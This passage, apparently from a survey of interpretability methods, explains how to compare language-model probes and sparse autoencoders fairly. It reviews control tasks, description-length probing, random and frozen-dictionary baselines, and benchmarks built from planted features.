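Zhang and Bowman suspected that an untrained LSTM passes along the identities of nearby words, so that a probe with many examples can memorise combinations of words and their tags. They tested this by training probes to predict a neighbouring word from the LSTM's state, and the probes did better on the untrained networks than on any of the trained ones. An untrained network is therefore a stronger baseline than it sounds. Depending on how much data the probe gets, a researcher could report a gap of 3 points or 15 between trained and untrained versions of the same kind of network.

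### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and replaced the task. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which it keeps in every sentence. "Dog" might always be a preposition. The tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define

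selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from LSTMs.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task but 21.6 points higher on the random one, so its high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not consistently help.

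Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). On an untrained LSTM reading ELMo's word vectors, the probe's accuracy was 96.3% and its selectivity was 20.6. By accuracy alone, the second layer barely beats the untrained network, and it does slightly worse when the probe is the large MLP.

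Hewitt and Liang suggest, plausibly, that probes on the first layer may rely more on word identity. But the second layer's higher selectivity comes entirely from a lower score on the random tags (65.2%). This shows that words are harder to identify from that layer, not that it represents parts of speech better.

One weakness of control tasks with random labels is that the score depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other tests suggested the opposite. It concludes that random labels do not guarantee that the probe alone learns the control task, because the representation may also help.

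Control tasks work best when researchers design them to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a given state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any other pattern. The paper scores probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random state where patching succeeds above a random state where it fails. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

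### How many bits do the labels take?

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. As with the description length of an SAE, they count the bits a sender must transmit. Here the receiver already has the activations, so the bits cover only the labels and the cost of conveying the probe. Their baseline is a uniform code, which ignores the activations and treats all K labels as equally likely. For n labels,

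compression = n × log₂ K / description length

In their "online" version, the sender transmits a small batch with the uniform code. Both sides train the same probe on that batch, use its predictions to encode a larger batch, retrain, and so on. A label that the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode.

Suppose there are 1,000 words and four tags, so the uniform code needs 2,000 bits. The first 100 tags take 200 bits. If the probe gives each correct tag a probability of 0.5, the next 400 take 400 bits. If the probability rises to 0.9 after retraining, the last 500 take about 76. The total is 676 bits, a compression of about 3. With random tags, the probe might do no better than chance on the second batch (800 bits) and reach a probability of only 0.5 on the third (500 bits). The total is then 1,500 bits, a compression of 1.3, even if more data would eventually give both probes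 the same accuracy.

In the ELMo experiment, the uniform code for 950,028 words and 45 tags needs about 5,095 kilobits (of 1,024 bits each). On the first layer, the online code needed 96 kilobits for real tags and 515 for random ones, which is 53 and 9.9 times shorter than the uniform code. On ELMo's word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags needed 302 kilobits and the real ones 173. Of ten probe designs, eight were more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but none gave the random tags a shorter description length.

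A compression ratio still needs a control. In a second set of experiments on parts of speech, compression was 58.8 for ELMo's first layer, 38.5 for the same layer with random weights and 24.5 for the word vectors alone. Context therefore raised compression by 34.3 in the trained network and by 14.0 in the untrained one. A reader who saw only the 38.5 might take it as evidence of learned grammar, even though that layer was untrained.

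The uniform code is also a weak baseline when some labels are much more common than others. If there are two labels and one covers 90% of examples, a code based only on label frequency uses 0.47 bits per label instead of 1, a compression ratio of 2.1 without any information from activations. Voita and Titov mention this frequency code but compute their ratios against the uniform one. This makes their ratios hard to compare across tasks, but it doesn't affect comparisons between real and random networks on the same task.

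### Probing by pruning

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) probe a model by removing parts of it instead of adding a large classifier. They learn a mask that sets some weights to zero, leave the other weights unchanged, and train a small classifier on the output. They applied this method to BERT and compared it with an MLP probe. As controls, they randomised either all the weights or only those above the word vectors.

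| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Random above the word vectors | Entirely random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech | MLP | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Grammatical links between words | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Grammatical links between words | MLP | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
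| Names of people, places and organisations | MLP | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the subnetwork probe is better at finding what a model has learned and worse at learning the task itself. The first claim holds on all three tasks. The second rests mainly on the result for names in the entirely random network, since the other differences on random networks are small and sometimes in the opposite direction. Masks also found much less in random weights than in trained ones, especially for grammatical links, which bears on the worry that a mask can create a behaviour the model lacks.

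The paper also varies how finely the mask divides the weights, and it counts the bits needed to specify the mask. With one bit for each of BERT's 72 weight matrices, the subnetwork probe was already accurate on parts of speech and grammatical links, while the MLP's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits. The 72 bits exclude part of the probe, the classifier on top, which contains 768 weights for every part of speech. The comparison is still fair because both probes have such a classifier.

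### Choosing a few neurons

A sparse probe reads only k neurons, so the researcher has to choose which ones. This is the best-subset problem again, but a good set is easier to find here because the researcher can retrain the probe's weights for each set of neurons without running the rest of the model.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of choosing which neurons in seven Pythia models to probe for over 100 properties of text, such as its language or whether a word is a verb. The simplest method ranks neurons by the difference between their average activation on examples with and without the property. Another trains a probe on many neurons and ranks them by the size of their weights. The optimal method searches for the set of neurons with the lowest training loss and can prove that no other set has a lower one. The scores below are F1 on held-out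 text. F1 combines the share of the probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects.

| Neurons (k) | Random | Ranked by mean difference | Ranked by probe weight | Optimal search | Optimal minus best ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.831 | −0.001 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.861 | +0.004 |
| 3 | 0.663 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.876 | +0.005 |
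| 4 | 0.690 | 0.874 | 0.882 | 0.884 | +0.002 |
| 5 | 0.712 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.891 | +0.001 |
| 6 | 0.729 | 0.884 | 0.897 | 0.896 | −0.001 |
| 7 | 0.743 | 0.887 | 0.902 | 0.899 | −0.003 |
| 8 | 0.755 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 0.902 | −0.004 |

The optimal search scores at most half a point higher than the best ranking, and it scores lower with six or more neurons. It can score lower because its guarantee of optimality applies to the training loss, not to F1 on new text. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues restricted the search to the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference and stopped it after a minute, a limit it often reached. The table therefore doesn't rule out a better set among the layer's thousands of other neurons.

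A small difference in score can mean a large difference in the number of neurons needed. Five optimally chosen neurons score 0.891, while the mean-difference ranking needs eight to reach 0.890, so the compression ratio is 1.6. Ranking by probe weight reaches 0.890 with five neurons, so the ratio against that baseline is 1. Against random neurons, the ratio is more than 8, because eight random neurons score lower than the single best-ranked one.

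Two choices by Gurnee and colleagues helped the random neurons score higher. Before training any probe, they kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference in each layer, and they report the best layer for each method. In the largest model, this filtering discards about 94% of a layer's neurons.

Random selection can also do well because many neurons carry similar information. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, grouped BERT's 9,984 neurons by how closely their activations correlate, then kept one random neuron from each group. They could discard 85% of the neurons this way without lowering the average accuracy of classifiers for 11 tasks. When they selected neurons for a particular task, they could remove at least 92%. The task-specific set is at least 12.5 times smaller than the full set, but only about half the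 size of the set chosen by correlation without any labels, so much of the 12.5-fold reduction reflects general redundancy.

### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Researchers often use a single probe both to rank neurons and to test the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the two steps. They studied attributes such as tense and gender in nine languages, using multilingual BERT. They took one ranking from a linear probe, one from a Gaussian probe, which fits a bell curve to each label's activations, and one from differences in mean activation. They also reversed each ranking and added a random one, then tested all seven with both probes.

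In about half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking of neurons than the other did with its own ranking. The Gaussian probe often did better because it memorised words, as its lower selectivity shows. In other cases it fitted the data badly and did worse even with its best neurons. Testing each method's ranking only with that method's probe would have attributed the probe's strengths and weaknesses to the ranking.

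Antverg and Belinkov then tested whether the model uses the selected neurons. They shifted the neurons' values towards the average for another label and counted how often only the intended attribute of the model's prediction changed, as when "makes" became "made". For singular and plural in Spanish at layer 12, this happened for 40% of predictions with 80 neurons from the mean-difference ranking, compared with 23% with 150 from the linear ranking and 16% with 140 from the Gaussian ranking. The mean-difference ranking was usually the weakest of the three in the probing tests, so the best neurons for a probe are not necessarily those the model relies on.

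The choice of intervention also mattered. For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting 50 neurons changed 49% of predictions, while setting the same 50 to zero changed 1%. A researcher who used only zero ablation might have concluded that the model does not use these neurons.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better on SAE features than on ordinary activations, using 113 yes-or-no datasets. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, names of basketball players and ungrammatical sentences. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose mean activation differed most between the two classes, then fit a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The baseline probes used ordinary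 activations with logistic regression and four other methods, each with ten settings to choose from.

Kantamneni and colleagues choose the best method on validation data and report its AUC on separate test data. Choosing the best SAE probe by its test score would have favored probes that scored well by chance. The researchers run this procedure once with only ordinary probes available and once with SAE probes added. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the test AUC.

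With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. An extra option can lower the score when a probe does better on the validation data than on the test data. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more in harder conditions, so they tried four:

- With scarce data, they used between 2 and 1,024 training examples, and adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain.
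- With unbalanced classes, positive examples made up between 5% and 95% of the data, and again there was no meaningful gain.
- With noisy labels, they flipped up to half of the training labels and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe was no better.
- With shifted inputs, such as text in another language, they tested eight datasets, and SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression.

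A readable feature can fail when the language of the text changes. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

These results conflicted with an earlier report from Anthropic, in which Bricken and colleagues (2024) found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Their probes used each feature's maximum over all the tokens in a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. For their baseline, Bricken and colleagues also took the maximum of each coordinate of the ordinary activations. This baseline is weak because the maximum of an arbitrary coordinate doesn't show whether a particular topic came up anywhere in the text, as a feature's maximum does.

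Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a stronger rival that learns which tokens to read. It computes

score = sum over tokens t of wₜ × (xₜ · v)

where xₜ is the activation at token t, v is a learned direction, and the weights wₜ come from a second learned direction and sum to 1. They ran the comparison on a random sample of 60 datasets.

| SAE probe reads | Ordinary probe reads | SAE probe wins |
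|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever of the two does better on validation data | Last token or learned weighting, chosen the same way | 8.7% |

Giving only the SAE probe access to the whole text raised its win rate about ninefold, to 19.6%. Strengthening the baseline probe then cut that rate to 8.7%. Most of the apparent advantage came from how the probes used the text, although the drop involves only a handful of datasets and a win rate doesn't measure the size of the wins.

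Features helped the researchers notice faults in datasets. In a set of human-written and AI-written texts, a feature for punctuation had an AUC of 0.82 because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. The researchers also found this fault by looking at which tokens logistic regression responded to most. In a grammar dataset, one feature beat both probes on sentences that human annotators had apparently mislabelled. But its accuracy on the whole corrected set was about the same as theirs, so it must have done worse on the other sentences.

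### Replies and later results

Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE features beat ordinary activations on safety-related classification. They combined all the SAE features across tokens and reduced each to on or off, but took the ordinary activations from the last token only. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, argues that this need not contradict the negative results of Kantamneni and colleagues, because the two studies also differ in their classifiers and in how they select features. It cautions against attributing the whole disagreement to how the probes combine tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tested on–off features and found no significant benefit, so reducing features to on or off is unlikely to explain the disagreement by itself.

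SAEs may score worse than probes because nobody knows a language model's true features, so the datasets may test for the wrong properties. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests this explanation with artificial activations built from known features. Logistic regression probes detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. Each probe trained on labels for its own feature, while the SAE had to discover the features without labels. The result shows that SAEs lose information even when the right features exist, but not that a probe could replace an SAE when a researcher doesn't know what to look for.

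Newer SAEs have improved more against other SAEs than against ordinary probes. The design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beats earlier SAEs on SAEBench's sparse-probing test at both layers and both sparsity levels tested, but its advantage over them is only marginal on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), even random dictionaries trailed trained SAEs by only 3–8% when probes used five features.

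The way a baseline probe is trained can matter as much as the input it is given. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained several kinds of probe, including SAE probes, to detect spam and dishonest answers. With one to ten positive examples, adding hundreds or thousands of negatives instead of balancing the classes raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. A new method could therefore look better by that much if the baseline probe were trained only on balanced data.

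*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares probes on selected SAE features with probes on four baselines: the full activation, the activation without its largest direction of variation, that direction alone, and 20 random active features. The full activation tests whether the SAE has lost information, the single direction tests whether one dominant signal would have been enough, and the random features test whether the selection matters.

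## Do trained dictionaries beat random ones?

An SAE always returns a list of features, and some of them will look meaningful. To test whether training the dictionary mattered, researchers can compare the SAE's features with random directions, with features from an untrained network, or with those of an SAE that has some of its weights frozen at their random initial values. Trained dictionaries clearly beat the baselines in most of the earliest comparisons. Their lead is smaller in recent ones, partly because those baseline dictionaries are also trained.

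### Random directions, components and neurons

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, compared SAE features from the residual stream of Pythia-70M with random directions, the model's own coordinates, and directions found by two older methods. These were principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and independent component analysis, which finds directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. For 150 features of each kind, GPT-4 described each feature from text that strongly activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activation on other text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

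SAE features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. In layer 4 they were comparable to independent components, and in the final layer they were barely better. The model's own coordinates (residual-stream "neurons") were no more interpretable than random directions, so they are a very weak baseline.

The comparison might have favoured the SAE because its features are active only above a learned threshold, while a random direction or a principal component counts as active on every input with even a slightly positive projection onto it. Cunningham and colleagues checked this by capping the number of principal or independent components active at once at the SAE's average number of active features. They found that the difference in thresholds explained only a small fraction of the gap.

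They also used the name task in Pythia-410M to test whether features affect the output. They replaced the strengths of selected features with those from a sentence containing a different name and measured how close the model's predictions came to its predictions for that sentence. Getting equally close took fewer replacements with SAE features than with principal components. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the benefit came from sparsity, not just from learning a dictionary.

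*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger baseline, the 512 neurons in the MLP block of a one-layer transformer. One author rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In another test, a language model used descriptions of the features and neurons to predict which output tokens each one promotes. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

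These results show that features are easier to interpret than neurons, but the interpretable patterns could come from the text instead of the model. Bricken and colleagues therefore shuffled the entries within each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained another SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as code, and the researchers found no sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training gives the model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

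### SAEs on transformers that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used three kinds of untrained model. The first was the model before its first training step. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance in each matrix, either throughout the model or everywhere except the vectors that represent tokens. As a further control, they kept the trained model but replaced each token's vector with random noise, drawn anew every time the token appeared.

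They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe them. In the "fuzzing" test, the language model used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In "detection", it judged whether a passage contained any such token. Features from the untrained models often scored close to those from the trained ones, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and untrained was wider in the smallest model, which fits the clearer difference Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer transformer.

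SAEs also reconstructed the trained and untrained models' activations about equally well. One measure was explained variance, the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures. Loss recovered is uninformative here, because an untrained model predicts badly whether it uses its own activations or the SAE's reconstructions of them.

The scores are probably high because an untrained transformer still gives each token a consistent vector and passes it along, as untrained LSTMs do. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to "papers" and another to "trainers". Such features are easy to describe and predict, even though the model has learned nothing about papers or trainers.

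The argument can be put in terms of linear algebra. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero strengths and D contains their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The strengths in z stay the same and only the directions change, so an SAE can still find a sparse description. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random two-layer network could make its input easier to describe sparsely, even when the input was Gaussian noise. They leave open how much each effect contributes in a transformer.

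Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate trained from untrained models, the entropy of each feature's activation across different tokens. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models. In the untrained models, it tended to be lower and did not show the same rise.

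The noise control had consistently high entropy, but nobody could explain its features, so high entropy alone is not a sign of quality. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and also matched their descriptions well. An average interpretability score does not show this difference because single-token features count as much as abstract ones.

The interpretability scores did not reflect other differences either. One SAE on Pythia-1B had a dictionary only twice the width of the activations and four active features per token, compared with 64 times the width and 32 active features for the standard SAE. It reconstructed the activations much worse but had similar interpretability scores.

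Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores are not enough to show that SAEs capture learned computation, not that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. They cite a contrasting result from Karvonen and colleagues (2024), whose SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Individual words are rare and meaningful by themselves, but useful chess concepts may not be, so a random network has less readable structure to pass along.

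### Recovering features that researchers planted

Researchers can also check directly whether an SAE recovers known features by building artificial activations from them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the known features. Each activation is the sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so their settings matched the data.

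The paper tests four designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each input. BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a batch, so the number can vary between inputs. JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each feature. Matryoshka requires smaller subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by themselves, which encourages them to learn the most general features. The table shows how many planted features have a close match in the dictionary.

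| Design | All features equally common | Some features much more common than others |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three designs that failed in the middle column still explained about 67% of the variance. In the last column, all four explained about 71%, although TopK found roughly five times as many features as the others. Explained variance is therefore weak evidence of whether an SAE has found the right directions.

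The 7–9% figure counts rare and common features equally, although in that experiment a feature's chance of being active ranges from about 1 in 16 to 3 in a million. The paper reports that the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. The most common 8% account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. TopK's result is therefore much better than it sounds, while the other three designs miss roughly half the activity.

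The features in this test also interfere with one another. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in absolute value, so 20 active features create interference of about √20 × 0.1, or 0.45 times the strength of a typical feature. However, TopK's near-perfect score in the middle column shows that the activations contained enough information to find the features, so interference cannot fully explain why the other designs failed.

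*SynthSAEBench* is less crowded and more realistic. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time, which reduces the same interference estimate to 0.21. Some features are correlated, and many form hierarchies in which a specific feature, such as "dog", can be active only if a more general one, such as "animal", is. The SAEs have 4,096 features, because developers' dictionaries probably also have fewer features than the language models they are trained on.

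Matryoshka SAEs learned the best features on this benchmark despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select features one at a time and subtract each before selecting the next, reconstructed best but learned poor features. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose while its match to the true features fell. It apparently used accidental overlaps between directions to improve reconstruction.

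The best design differs between the two papers. When *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* ran its four designs on this benchmark with an L0 of 20, TopK did best, with an average similarity to the true features of 0.64, and Matryoshka did worst, at 0.31. Designs with higher explained variance also recovered features better here. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* measures recovery by finding the closest learned direction for each true feature, while *SynthSAEBench* pairs learned and true features one to one. Training settings may also differ, so neither ranking reliably shows which design suits a real model.

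### Freezing part of the dictionary

For real activations, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares each SAE with versions of itself that cannot learn freely. An SAE's encoder decides which features are active and how strongly, and its decoder stores their directions. The paper uses three controls:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, while the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random starting weights, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
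- A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. The encoder learns freely.

The researchers trained these on one layer of Llama 3 8B and two layers of Gemma 2 2B, with 32 times as many features as activation dimensions. They report that the controls score about the same as trained SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90 for the trained SAEs), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

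The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model can use a feature's description to tell text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. The probing score is the accuracy of a probe that reads a single feature. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact and leave others alone. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still state that Parisians speak French. The causal editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others.

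The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

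No single control achieves all the headline scores. The frozen decoder gets the 0.69 for probing but does badly at causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder gets the 0.73 for causal editing but does worse at probing. The fully frozen versions also reconstruct much less. The frozen decoder leaves 43% of the variance unexplained, nearly three times as much as the trained SAE.

Even the frozen decoder's directions carry some information about the data. They come from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they tend to point where the activations vary most. With directions drawn uniformly, explained variance was only 0.43 and the probing score was 0.67.

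As with faithfulness, the zero point affects how close two scores look. Guessing would score 0.5 on the probing and interpretability tests. In single-feature probing, the trained SAE scores 0.221 above guessing. The frozen decoder scores 0.192 above it, which is 87% of the trained SAE's margin, and the frozen encoder reaches 62%. On the interpretability test, a score of 0.87 is about 93% as far above guessing as a score of 0.90. These are still strong results for controls with random parts, but not all of them match the trained SAE.

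Causal editing has a similar floor. An edit that does nothing averages about 0.5, because it fails to change the chosen fact but preserves all the others. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53, barely above that floor, so only layer 12 of Gemma offers a useful test of causal editing. One frozen decoder on Llama scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE, even though it collapsed in training, explained none of the variance and gave probes that did no better than guessing.

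The paper also tested statistically whether the trained SAE differed from each control in each setting. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-feature probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The remaining comparisons do not show that the trained SAE and the controls are equal, because a test with only three runs per version can miss a real difference.

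### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder produces the closest match in causal editing and scores 0.88 on interpretability, so much depends on whether it counts as random. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. The result can be written as

new direction = 0.8 × starting direction + 0.6 × learned direction

where the learned direction is at right angles to the starting one and training can choose it freely.

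In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given feature has a cosine of only about 0.09 with it. Turning that direction 37 degrees towards the feature raises the cosine to about 0.67. A soft-frozen dictionary, which allows such a turn, can therefore come much closer to a particular feature than a random one can.

The paper gives a different calculation, in which the chance of a random starting direction lying within 0.8 of an arbitrary feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. The paper concludes that the control can align with meaningful features only by luck. The calculation correctly rules out exact alignment, but a direction can be useful without matching a feature exactly.

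A stricter limit on how far the directions can move gives better evidence. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, a direction can turn by only 18 degrees, and the best match for a feature rises to about 0.39. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, while single-feature probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. Reconstruction therefore depends more on this limit than the downstream scores do. But even this control learns, and it no longer matches the trained SAE on causal editing.

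The researchers chose the soft-frozen control because the directions in ordinary SAEs also change little early in training. After 10% of training, a JumpReLU SAE explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their starting values. They take this as a sign that SAEs score well by making small adjustments to random directions. A soft-frozen SAE therefore resembles an ordinary one that stopped training early, so it is not surprising that the two perform similarly.

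It also matters which part is frozen. Interpretability and probing tests depend on when features are active, which the encoder determines. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn useful patterns, although it must learn them while reconstructing activations from random directions. A frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant control, and it does considerably worse. Only about 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. A random encoder produces some readable features, but the interpretability test still distinguishes it from a trained one.

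### Are the dictionaries or the metrics at fault?

If a control scores as well as a trained SAE, the metric may not be sensitive enough to distinguish them, the SAE may contain little that the control lacks, or the control may have learned much of what the SAE did. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes its findings as "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs". An audit of the metrics mostly supports that interpretation.

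In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) evaluated the same Gemma SAE five times with different random seeds. For a difference between two single runs to be reliable, it had to reach 0.035 in single-feature probing and 0.016 in automated interpretability. The headline gap of 0.03 is below the threshold for probing but above the one for interpretability. These thresholds are only a rough guide to the frozen-control results, which come from different SAEs and some different procedures, and whose probing scores are averages over three runs. The headline gap of 0.01 in causal editing is much smaller than the standard deviation between runs in the frozen-control experiments, which was about 0.04–0.05.

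Chanin then trained 35 SAEs on *SynthSAEBench* and checked whether the metrics gave higher scores to dictionaries that matched the true features better. Sparse probing generally did, but it reached its ceiling too early, so very different dictionaries could get similar scores. When probes could use 16 features, accuracy at detecting a single planted feature was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, even though the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

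Other common metrics were worse. Spurious correlation removal measures how well deleting selected features removes a bias from a classifier. Chanin built a perfect dictionary from the planted features, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on this metric. When the test deleted 500 features, better dictionaries tended to score lower, and on a real model the score fell as an SAE trained. Failing to beat a random control on such a metric would not be evidence against a dictionary.

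Chanin could not check automated interpretability this way because it needs real text, or causal editing because it needs a working language model. Heap and colleagues' results are the best evidence that average interpretability scores miss something important. Causal editing already calls for caution because its scores were near the floor in two of the three settings.

The experiments with planted features are stronger evidence against trained dictionaries, because they compare learned directions with the true ones instead of relying on a proxy. *SynthSAEBench* builds its activations from linear directions, as SAEs assume, and so attributes the remaining errors to SAE designs and training rather than to that assumption. But its authors do not know how many features a real model has, how strongly they overlap or how often they occur together, so the share of planted features that an SAE misses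 does not estimate the share it misses in Gemma.

Good recovery of planted features does not establish that training finds better features in a real model. TopK found nearly all of the planted features when they were equally common, yet on real activations its frozen versions performed almost as well as the trained one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* attributes TopK's success with planted features to the simplicity of the artificial data. The trained TopK SAE may also have found better features in Gemma that the metrics did not capture.

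Training the frozen controls on artificial activations with planted features would help separate these explanations. If a soft-frozen SAE came nearly as close to the planted features as a fully trained one, its good scores on real activations would probably reflect real learning. If it stayed far from them but scored as well on probing as the trained one, the problem would be with the metric.

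## What should a paper report for the comparison to be honest?

Each kind of claim needs its own comparison. A frozen dictionary is the right control for a claim that training found better features, but it doesn't help judge whether a circuit is minimal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, criticizes many papers for claiming gains without adequately comparing against obvious alternatives, including random activations and individual neurons.

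### Matching the comparison to the claim

The table lists seven common claims. "Published" marks a comparison that researchers have recommended or set out as a test. "Inferred" marks one that follows from published results but not from a published recommendation.

| Claim | Comparison it needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit is better than chance | Random subsets of the same size, under the same ablation | Published, by Shi and colleagues |
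| This method finds better circuits | Well-tuned rankings that take little compute, applied to the same components | Partly published, for pruning; inferred for circuits |
| The circuit is minimal | The smallest subset that any search has found at the same faithfulness | Inferred |
| This unit gives sparser circuits | The strongest rival unit, with the attribution method that suits it best | Published for MLP neurons, by Arora and colleagues; the choice of attribution method is inferred |
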